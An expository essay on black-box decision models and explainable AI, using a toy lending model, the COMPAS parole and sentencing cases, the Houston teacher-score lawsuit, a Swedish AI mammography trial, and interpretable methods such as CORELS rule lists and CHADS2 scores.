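# Explaining black-box decisions: why opaque AI decisions matter and what explanations can deliver

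## What makes a decision a black box

In the study of automated decisions, a black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Lenders use predictive models to decide who gets credit, employers use them to filter job applications, doctors use them to help diagnose patients, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. These decisions are high-stakes because they seriously affect someone's liberty, health, income or opportunities. Often the person affected cannot find out the reasons for a decision, and sometimes the official who signs it cannot either.

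The two competing remedies are to build models that people can read, or to keep the unreadable model and attach an explanation to its outputs. The second is the main focus of a research field called explainable AI, or XAI. Whether either remedy works depends on what people cannot see and which people cannot see it.

### From past records to a refusal

A predictive model is a computer program that takes facts about a case (the inputs) and estimates something not yet known (the output). In lending, the inputs might be income, age and home address, and the output is the risk of default, or failure to repay. With machine learning, nobody hand-writes the rule that turns inputs into an output. During training, a learning algorithm goes through the records of earlier borrowers and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs fit what those borrowers did as closely as it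 can make them. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces the opacity of such systems to training. Developers choose the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but they typically do not choose the final parameter values.

The model outputs a score, and somebody has to set a threshold to turn that score into a decision. For example, an imaginary lender might use a model with only two inputs, whether the applicant's income is low and whether their debt is high, and refuse anyone with a risk score above 0.50.

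| Applicant | Default risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income, normal debt | 0.10 | Lend |
| Normal income, high debt | 0.20 | Lend |
| Low income, normal debt | 0.30 | Lend |
| Low income, high debt | 0.90 | Refuse |

One applicant has a low income and high debt, and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant gets only a letter of refusal and never sees the table. The loan officer doesn't see the table either, only the score of 0.90 and the instruction to refuse. Anyone who has the table can check an explanation of the refusal against it, but this is seldom possible in real cases.

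High debt alone raises the risk by 0.10, and low income alone raises it by 0.20. If the two effects simply added to the starting risk of 0.10, the applicant would score 0.40 and get the loan. The model returns 0.90, and the extra 0.50 comes from the combination of high debt and low income. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it makes even this tiny model hard to explain in a sentence.

The lender chooses the threshold, which is not part of the model. If a repaid loan earns the lender *g* and a default costs it *L*, lending at risk *p* is profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*, or *p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*). A threshold of 0.50 suits a lender whose gain and loss are equal. A lender that earns 1,000 on a repaid loan of 10,000, and loses the whole sum on a default, would set the threshold at about 0.09 and reject all four kinds of applicant using the same model. Explaining only the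 score therefore leaves out part of the decision.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes two kinds of black box: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that is proprietary. The imaginary lender's model is a black box only because it is secret. If the lender published the four-row table, anyone could follow it, whereas publishing the millions of parameters of a large neural network would do little to help most people understand it. Some models are both secret and complicated, and one commercial reason is that rivals can easily reconstruct a very simple model from its outputs.

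The sociologist Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. A decision is opaque to a person who cannot find out or cannot understand its grounds. The first source is secrecy, and the usual example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts consult on bail and parole. The second, which is not in Rudin's pair, is lack of technical skill. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains credit models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression gives each input a weight, adds the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. A statistician shown the weights could say what each one does, but most borrowers could not. The third source is scale and complexity, which can make a decision opaque even to the statistician. The parameters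 of a deep neural network interact in such tangled ways that, as Zednik explains, someone who knows every value still finds it almost impossible to predict how a given input will turn into an output.

Later writers have added to the list. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish between keeping a model's workings secret and keeping its existence secret. In the second case, the refused applicant might well assume that the loan officer made the decision without a model. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) adds opacity that comes from too much information, or from information in a form its recipients cannot use. An applicant who received four hundred pages of software documentation would learn about as little of the lender's reasons as one who received nothing, whether or not the lender meant to hide them.

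Opacity can be somebody's choice as well as a technical fact. Secrecy is plainly a choice. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls it "shallow opacity", the kind that a party in power could lift whenever it wanted. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that complexity is a choice too, because the organisation making the decision picks the algorithm and so controls how hard the result will be to understand. According to the same article, opaque models often predict only slightly better than explainable ones, and even the owner of an unexplainable model can usually disclose something useful, such as the system's objectives or its training data. The accuracy gap varies with the kind of data, and much of the dispute over black boxes is about its size. However large it is, a lender that buys a more complicated model has decided that any extra accuracy is worth the loss of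 understanding, and without a legal duty to disclose, it makes that decision alone.

### Opaque to whom

Writing in 2009 about computer simulations in science, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a system as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Zednik applies this definition to machine learning, where it implies that no model is opaque in itself. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues had already sorted the people around a model by role in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018). Four of these roles matter most for the loan.

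The developer (roughly, the "provider" in the EU AI Act) can inspect every parameter, but that may not help much if the model is complicated. In Zednik's example, a lawyer tells engineers that their loan model discriminates. The engineers cannot efficiently correct it unless they know which of its internal variables produce the discrimination.

The loan officer works for the lender, which the Act would call the "deployer", and needs to know what a score means. Zednik gives the example of a bank employee who sees the output 0.794 and does not know that it signals a fairly high risk. Suppose the refused applicant mentions a pay rise due next month. The officer does not know whether income is among the model's inputs or how much a rise would matter, so cannot tell what to do with the news.

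The applicant is the person affected by the lender's decision. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter contrast the questions system builders ask, such as "Is the system working as intended?", with those an affected person asks, such as "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" A diagram of the model's architecture would be some help to the builders but none to the applicant.

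An auditor needs to see the pattern across many decisions, so the reasons for one refusal don't help much. Zednik's auditor wants to know whether the model has learned to connect a foreign place of birth with high risk. Even the imaginary lender's full table would not settle that, because birthplace is not an input. Immigrants might still make up most of the bottom row, but only the lender's records of who applied would show it.

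Not all of these people want the opacity to end. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a model they understand too well. The worry has some basis. Lipton describes how borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by requesting higher credit limits and keeping their spending the same, which doesn't change their ability to repay.

### The vocabulary

An *interpretable model* is one whose form its makers have restricted so that people can follow how it reaches each output. Rudin thinks no all-purpose definition is possible, because a restriction that is useful for medical records may be useless for photographs. Typical restrictions are using only a few inputs or guaranteeing that the output can only rise as some input rises. The lender's table would qualify if the lender disclosed it.

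A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate method after the model is built. It is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Suppose the lender buys such a tool, and it produces the rule "refuse if income is low". The rule fails on the third row of the table, where the model scores a low-income applicant at 0.30 and the lender lends, but it agrees with the model on the other three.

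*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and agreement on outputs does not guarantee it. Suppose everyone in the lender's files with both low income and high debt lives in one district, and nobody else does. The rule "refuse anyone from that district" would then match every decision, so it would have perfect *fidelity*, a common name for agreement on outputs. But it would give the applicant a false explanation, because the model does not use addresses. Rudin makes this argument about predictions of re-arrest. A second model built to explain those predictions could use race, although the original used only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

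Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation. "Your income is too low" is highly plausible to a refused applicant, but it is at best a partial explanation of this lender's decision. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by how convincing an explanation sounds, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model somewhere, and the practical question is how often and in which cases.

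Lipton defines *transparency* as the opposite of opacity, meaning some understanding of how the model works. It can apply at three levels. A person may be able to work through the whole model and reproduce its output, make sense of each part separately, or understand the algorithm that trained it. Lipton distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still sorts models by these three levels in 2026.

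Other authors use the same words differently. Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that interpretability is a property of explanations, not of models. Tomsett and colleagues call a system transparent to the extent that it comes with information about its internals and training data, whether or not anyone understands that information. A draft from the US standards institute, NIST (2021), ties transparency to whether the output is enough to evaluate compliance, and uses "explainability" for what Lipton would call transparency. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticized the "interchangeable misuse" of terms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), but with little effect. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 interview participants regarded "explainability" and "interpretability" as the same thing. As a result, two people can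 agree that a bank's model must be transparent even though one expects the bank to publish a formula and the other expects a letter that clearly explains the decision.

### The model, the world and the justification

Researchers in this field usually use "explaining" to mean explaining how the model works, which Rudin warns against confusing with explaining how the world works. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may show vaccination as raising or lowering the risk, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. If they are missing, vaccination can stand in for frailty, because frail people are more likely to get the vaccine. "Vaccination raises the score" would then be true of the model but very misleading as medical guidance.

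The loan example works the same way. The table shows that the model's output would drop from 0.90 to 0.30 if the applicant's debt fell to normal, but it doesn't show whether the applicant would become more likely to repay. Someone who pays off a bank debt by borrowing from a cousin changes the model's input but may be no more likely to repay the loan.

Neither kind of explanation shows that the lender was right to refuse. Zerilli observes that most XAI research values explanations because they let people assess whether a decision is justified, but people still have to make that assessment. Selbst and Barocas think that people usually make it by intuition, without noticing. Low income and high debt sound like good reasons to refuse a loan, so a reader who learns that the model uses them goes straight from understanding the rule to accepting it. If "high debt" in the table were replaced with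 "applied after midnight" and every number stayed the same, the description would be just as complete, but the applicant would surely want to know why the time of the application should matter.

Selbst and Barocas call such a model *nonintuitive*, and distinguish it from an *inscrutable* one, whose rules people can't understand even when they inspect them directly. A better description of the rules helps with inscrutability, but it doesn't help the applicant who applied after midnight, who already knows the rule and wants to know why the lender has it. Selbst and Barocas would look for that answer outside the model, in a record of how its developers built it, which alternatives they considered and what constraints they worked under.

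## Why it matters that a decision cannot be understood

Someone who loses a job or a parole hearing is harmed whether or not anyone can explain the decision. An argument against opacity therefore has to show what further harm opacity does. Lawyers and philosophers have offered four such arguments, and each has a premise that a critic could deny.

- **Errors.** Any system that makes many decisions gets some of them wrong. Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can correct it, and people miss mistakes in a process they cannot follow. So opacity leaves people paying for mistakes that someone could have put right.
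- **Contestation.** People who stand to lose something important have a right to challenge the decision. A challenge has to say what is wrong with the decision's grounds, and nobody can say that about grounds they cannot see. So opacity can empty a right of appeal that still exists on paper.
- **Planning.** People should have a fair chance to arrange their lives so that they qualify for benefits and avoid penalties. They need to know the rules to do it. So institutions that people cannot avoid must tell them the rules.
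- **Public power.** Officials who can take away someone's liberty or livelihood owe that person reasons. An official who does not understand a score cannot give reasons for relying on it. So officials should not rest such decisions on scores they do not understand.

The planning and public-power arguments would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. Three American cases from 2016 and 2017 raise some difficulties for the four arguments.

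### A wrong answer in a parole file

New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in July 2016, twenty-six years after police arrested him at sixteen for his part in an armed robbery that left a man dead. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but the board cited his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". Rodríguez wrote for help to Rebecca Wexler, a defence lawyer, who told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

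Rodríguez knew that one answer on his COMPAS questionnaire was wrong. Question 19 asked whether he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues, and the prison employee who filled in the form had ticked "yes". Rodríguez could not find out whether the mistake mattered, because Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated the weight of each answer as a trade secret. Outsiders could not rule out that question 19 had almost no effect.

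Rodríguez worked around this by comparing forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When staff reassessed another man and changed that answer from "yes" to "no", the man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This was good evidence that the question mattered a lot, but it did not prove that Rodríguez's own score would fall as far. COMPAS could contain interactions like the one between income and debt in the imaginary lender's table, and only someone with access to the model could check.

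In September 2016 the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez returned to the board in January 2017 with the same score, argued that it did not describe him, and won parole. Wexler writes in a shorter account, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), that without the weights Rodríguez could not persuade anyone to correct the error. Her longer account suggests a slightly different problem, since he had persuaded the coordinator but had no way to make the prison act.

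The argument about errors therefore needs narrowing. Rodríguez could see the mistake in the answers, but opacity hid the size of its effect, which he spent a lot of effort estimating. A published formula would have saved him that effort, but it would not have forced anyone to run the assessment again. Nobody can show that the wrong answer decided the first hearing, although the board named the score among its reasons. The secrecy continued after his case. Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) noted an op-ed in which the law professor Martha Rayner criticised the lack of transparency around the version of COMPAS that the board was using.

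### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned it when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison, followed by five under supervision. He argued on appeal that the secret score violated his constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information.

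Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighed his answers or turned them into scores. He could not even establish how it used his sex. The state said that COMPAS only compared men with other men, while Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor.

Wisconsin's supreme court upheld Loomis's sentence in July 2016. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers in the report and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The judge had seen no more of the assessment than Loomis had. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS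 assessment must carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy of the scoring method. The US Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

The court thus treated seeing the inputs as enough to contest a decision. That helps someone who thinks an input is wrong, but not someone whose answers are all correct and who thinks the model gives one of them far too much weight. Loomis made roughly this second complaint about the model's use of his sex.

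On public power, the court answered that the judge, rather than the software, has to supply the reasons. Bradley relied on the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That was enough to uphold the sentence, but either the score made no difference and the court did not need it, or it did and part of the sentence rested on grounds that nobody in the courtroom could examine. The philosopher Seth Lazar has argued for a stricter rule, which MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises as a "publicity requirement" that people at large must be able to know how governing power operates and to challenge it. Wisconsin's highest court could not have met that requirement. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson recorded that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had got few answers.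 The court had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

### Scores that nobody could recalculate

Houston's school district rated its teachers with scores from SAS, a private company that compared the test-score growth of each teacher's students with the state average. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued.

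The teachers could not find out whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. SAS kept its software secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district admitted that it never checked the results. An expert for the teachers had much more access to the code than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. The district would not correct one teacher's score, because that would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's score.

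In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim that using scores teachers could not check denied them a fair procedure. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests that could not be repeated because the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. He reasoned that the teachers were in a similar position because they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The ruling allowed the claim to go ahead but was not a final judgment. The district settled later that year. According to the union's announcement, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, it agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they cannot independently test.

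Smith did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that a public body making high-stakes decisions with algorithms too secret for a fair procedure should drop the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas also defined accuracy narrowly, as running the right data correctly through the vendor's own method. A neural network that no human could follow would pass this test if an independent expert could rerun it on the right data. The teachers had won an argument about access, which did not require the model to be readable.

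Their other claims failed. One, similar to the planning argument, was that the system was too vague to tell teachers how to earn a better rating. Smith replied that teachers knew a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about how the system worked. A rule can be definite enough for the Constitution and still be unfair or prone to error. Another claim was that the scores were an irrational way to find good teachers. But one of their own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and the law lets governments use imprecise methods.

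The two rulings can be reconciled because the scores were used differently. Loomis's judge gave reasons for the sentence that did not depend on the score, while the Houston district's policy made the score a reason to dismiss teachers. The more a decision depends on a score, the harder it is to justify keeping people from challenging the score.

### Knowing the rules in advance

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the fullest philosophical version of the planning argument. Vredenburgh starts from Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns the charge against him and so cannot avoid the punishment or dispute it. She says he lacks *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adjust one's behaviour to their rules. This includes having a say in what the rules are, planning around them, and holding someone to account when they go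 wrong. Vredenburgh thinks this ability matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically leave. Her examples include private institutions that distribute important goods, such as credit and jobs, so her argument applies to the imaginary lender, unlike the public-power argument.

In her view, an interest grounds a right only if it is weighty and under threat, the right is necessary to protect it, and the burden on everyone else is tolerable. Because of this last condition, she thinks people should get a high-level description of the rules, the main reasons for having them, and general information about what people in their position can do to get the result they want, rather than the source code or a personal account of each decision. They should also have free help from experts, much as welfare claimants have had caseworkers.

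In one of her examples, the Australian government looked for overpaid welfare by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once this general rule became public, claimants could use it to show that their debts were wrong, without knowing anything more about their own cases.

That method was simple, though. For complicated models, Vredenburgh would let institutions explain decisions with simpler rules that approximate the model, and this is the weakest part of her proposal. Suppose the lender gives the refused applicant the rule "refuse if income is low". The applicant could spend two years looking for better pay when paying off the debt would have been enough. Vredenburgh accepts that some approximations will be too poor, and says that when stakes are high and an institution is handing out harms or entitlements,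 it should not use a procedure that leaves people no chance to understand how to comply.

Knowing the rules may also be useless if no behaviour can satisfy them. ProPublica reported in 2025 on a Louisiana law that bars thousands of prisoners from early release based on a risk score. The score reflects facts that prisoners cannot change and does not count their efforts at rehabilitation. If the state published every weight, a prisoner could learn exactly why he is ineligible but could do nothing to become eligible. The planning argument therefore supports disclosing rules and also counts against rules that ignore what people do.

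In *No right to an explanation*, the philosophers Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They reject versions of the right that cover a specific bureaucratic decision, and versions that appeal to public reason, the idea that citizens owe one another justifications all can accept. The Houston ruling would still stand if they are right, because the teachers needed a way to check a calculation.

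### Human deciders are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet. People often don't know what drove their decisions, and the reasons they give afterwards may be wrong. Courts accept a judge's account of her reasons without asking what happened in her brain. On this view, an algorithm should have to come with an explanation at the same level as the judge's, and demands to see its inner workings go too far.

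The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of hearings at which New York's parole board refused parole. In 85% of them, the prisoner had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. The sample was unrepresentative and contained only refusals, so it can't be used to estimate how often the board overrides a low score, but in these cases the score was clearly not what kept people in prison. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* compared the board's decisions from 2012 to 2015 with machine-learning predictions of arrest, and estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. A prisoner might reasonably prefer an opaque model to the commissioners, whose decisions are also opaque.

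Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes justified, with more transparency required of algorithms than of people. Sentencing seems to be one such case. Wisconsin's appeal courts can overturn a sentence if the judge did not explain the reasoning, and a lawyer can object to a thin explanation, but nobody could ask COMPAS a follow-up question. A flaw in a statewide tool also affects cases in every county, whereas a harsh judge affects only that judge's own cases.

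Another problem with the objection is that most real systems combine people and software rather than using one or the other. Question 19 asked for an employee's opinion. Rodríguez found prisoners with violent incidents in the previous two years who had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no". In his own case, COMPAS kept the human judgement but converted it into a number, so the board could not easily see that it was an opinion.

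Zerilli and colleagues are right that people can have a fair hearing without a complete description of a machine's internals. Their argument is much less persuasive as a defence of giving people no reasons, which they do not propose. If commissioners are also hard to understand, that may be a reason to ask more of them.

### Testing instead of explaining

A different objection comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood, but they had evidence that the drugs helped. The philosopher Alex John London gives these examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He thinks that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion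 in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They doubt that existing explanation methods can reassure anyone about a decision for an individual patient, and would rather have hospitals validate their models thoroughly.

A Swedish trial shows what such testing can achieve. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software sorted the scans for reading by one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software is a neural network, and its manufacturer keeps the detailed training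 data secret. The software is therefore opaque through both complexity and secrecy.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them or before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a 12% difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show only that the software did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the data ruled out an increase above 18%. Screening with the software also caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave healthy women no more false alarms. For a health service deciding whether to adopt the system, these results are much better evidence than an account of how the network processes an image would be.

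An individual patient learns less from the trial. The software scores each scan from 1 to 10, and *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* reports that roughly a tenth of scans get each score. The trial's figures imply about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, including missed ones. Even if every woman with cancer had scored 10, about 92 of every 100 women with that score would not have had cancer. Recall for further tests is a stronger sign. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in the trial's interim results, doctors recalled 22 women per 1,000 in the software group and found about 6 cancers. A recalled woman therefore had a little over a one in four chance of having cancer. She still cannot learn from these averages whether she has it, what in her scan raised the score, or whether the software works well on breasts like hers.

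A patient in breast screening may not need to understand the software's decision. The radiologist can look at the marked area, and a biopsy can show whether it is cancerous without relying on the software. The patient and the hospital also want the same thing, an accurate diagnosis. The trial tested radiologists working with the software, so its results depend on their involvement. The results might not carry over to a hospital with different scanners or a later version of the software.

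Parole has none of these advantages. A prisoner who is refused parole stays in prison, so nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* calls this the "selective labels" problem, and deals with it partly by checking its predictions on people who were refused parole but later left prison when their sentences ended. Lenders have the same difficulty with applicants they turn away. Houston was worse off still, because there is no definitive test of good teaching to check a score against. Even high average accuracy would not have helped Rodríguez, whose problem was a wrong answer on his own form.

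In the legal cases, officials also used the scores without either explanation or testing. When Loomis's case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the state had not completed a study of whether COMPAS predicted well for its own population, and Houston did not audit its scores.

### Is interpretability the real goal?

Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people who ask for interpretable algorithms usually want something else, such as a justified decision or one that doesn't discriminate. Interpretability is one possible way to get these, and treating it as the goal makes people overlook other ways. She also thinks the word is too vague to guide anyone.

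Her diagnosis fits the three cases well. Rodríguez wanted the prison to correct an answer and run the assessment again. The Houston teachers wanted someone independent to repeat a calculation. An expert could have settled the dispute about the role of Loomis's sex by entering the same answers twice, once for a man and once for a woman, and comparing the scores. All of this requires access to the system rather than a model that people can read, and a court can arrange access without making anything public. Wexler's *Code of Silence* describes how courts already order companies in civil lawsuits to share secrets under a binding promise of confidentiality, and her *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* argues that criminal courts should not give trade secrets any special protection.

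But all of these remedies require someone to suspect a particular fault first. Loomis's expert would test the effect of sex because Loomis complained about it. Nobody would think to test whether a lender marks people down for applying after midnight, but anyone who read that rule in a four-row table would notice it at once. Krishnan's list of separate goals does not replace readability, because readability helps people find faults they had not thought to look for.

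### What each argument requires

Testing is enough to address concerns about errors when the worry is how often a system goes wrong overall and someone can later observe the right answer, as in breast screening. Correcting a mistake in one person's file requires access to the inputs and a right to have the result recalculated. The risk of errors is a reason to prefer a readable model only when the faults are ones that nobody suspects.

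To contest a decision, a person needs the reasons for that particular decision. Those reasons must be faithful to what the model did and show how much each disputed fact mattered, and someone outside the company must be able to check them. Rodríguez could have made his whole case if he had known how much question 19 actually affected his own score. Someone appealing against the rule itself would also need to know the rule.

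The planning argument requires more, because reasons given with a refusal come too late. People need to know the rule beforehand, and accurately enough that following it works. A readable model with published rules provides that. An approximate summary may be enough when the stakes are low, but it is a poor basis for organising several years of one's life.

When officials use a score to exercise public power, how well they must understand the model depends on how much the decision relies on the score. If a judge has sufficient reasons without the score, the model can stay unreadable, though the court may then have little reason to pay for it. If the score settles the matter, the official must understand the model's rule well enough to defend it as a reason for the decision. This requires a readable model. Testing is not a substitute, because a prisoner cannot learn from a good record of predictions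 why facts about him justify keeping him in prison.

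## Models that people can read

Developers make a model readable by limiting its form before training, so that the learning algorithm can produce only models within those limits.

*Sparsity* limits how many parts a model has, such as inputs or rules. Rudin defends it with psychological research suggesting that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. *Additivity* means that each input contributes separately to a total, so a reader can examine one input at a time. *Monotonicity* fixes the direction of an input's effect. A lender could require that more debt never lowers the estimated risk, even if data on past borrowers shows a different pattern. A model can also compare each new case with similar stored examples, much as a doctor recalls an earlier patient. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable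 Models*, sort the resulting models into three families, which weigh inputs, apply rules or compare instances.

### A rule list for predicting arrest

CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, is an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) presented in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. They trained it on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Rudin lays out one of the resulting models as follows, with the wording slightly simplified:

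```
IF      male and aged 18 to 20                             THEN arrest within two years
ELSE IF aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences     THEN arrest
ELSE IF four or more prior offences                        THEN arrest
ELSE    no arrest
```

That is the whole model, and on these records it is about as accurate as COMPAS. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. If Ana is 22 and has two prior offences, she is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the model predicts arrest. If Ben is 24 and has three, no rule fits him, so the last line predicts no arrest, although his record is longer than Ana's.

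Eric Loomis's appeal never established how COMPAS used his sex. Anyone reading this model can see that sex matters only between the ages of 18 and 20, when the model predicts arrest for a man with a clean record but not for a woman with the same record. A defence lawyer could immediately object to that difference at a hearing.

Ben has less reason to feel safe than the list suggests. Angelino and colleagues trained the model ten times with slightly different age bands, each time leaving out a different tenth of the data. Three of the ten lists had an extra rule that predicts arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, which would apply to Ben. The researchers also chose the age bands, replacing an earlier set that put everyone under 25 together.

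CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

*R* = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule. If λ = 0.01, each rule adds as much to the score as misclassifying 1% of the training cases. A three-rule list that gets 34% of cases wrong would score 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that cut the errors to 33.5% would raise the score to 0.375, so the algorithm would leave it out. If it cut them to 32%, the score would fall to 0.36 and the algorithm would include it. For the ten Florida lists, the researchers set λ at 0.005, so a rule had to prevent about 31 errors among some 6,200 training cases. The data don't determine λ, so whoever sets it decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

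### Proving that no better list exists

Finding a good short model is hard, even though the result is easy to read. In the Florida data, CORELS had about 122 possible conditions to choose from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", and these can form some 25 billion different lists of five rules. A rule list is a lopsided kind of *decision tree*, a model that sorts cases through a branching series of questions until each case reaches a leaf, an end point with a prediction. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, a result that *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) credits to Hyafil and Rivest in 1976. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though particular instances can still be manageable.

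CORELS uses branch and bound, a technique that discards huge numbers of lists without examining them. It builds each list from the top down. The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, so rules added later cannot correct mistakes made by earlier ones. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.36, and the algorithm is considering an opening of two rules that already misclassify 35% of cases. Any list with that opening must score at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so the algorithm can drop all of them in one step. If lists can have up to five rules, that removes about 1.7 million lists.

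Angelino and colleagues also had the search skip any rule that applies to less than a share λ of the cases, because such a rule can never reduce errors enough to offset the penalty for adding it. When two openings contain the same rules in a different order, the search follows up only the more accurate one. The most useful shortcut for the Florida data concerned people who match on every input but had different outcomes. If 60 of 100 such people were arrested again and 40 were not, every possible list gets at least 40 of them wrong. Counting those unavoidable errors early raises the minimum score of many openings, so the search can rule them out sooner. Without this shortcut, the search ran for over two hours and used up its memory before finishing.

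With all its shortcuts on, CORELS examined 28 million openings in about 36 seconds. Checking every list of up to ten rules would have taken an estimated 21 million years. The algorithm usually finds the best list early and spends most of its time ruling out the others. Once no remaining opening can lead to a better list, it certifies the best one found as optimal.

The certificate covers only the training data, the available conditions and the chosen λ, so it doesn't guarantee that the list will work well for new people. It is mainly useful for diagnosing failure. If a certified list predicts badly, its makers know that a better search won't help and that they need to allow more rules or find better inputs.

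### Points that add up

Doctors have long used scoring systems, which give whole-number points for a few facts about a patient and turn the total into a risk. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) includes the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the yearly risk of stroke for people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke.

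| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

A 78-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure has three points and a risk of 5.9%. If she had also had a stroke, she would have five points and a risk of 12.5%. A doctor can work this out at the bedside and see which facts the score leaves out.

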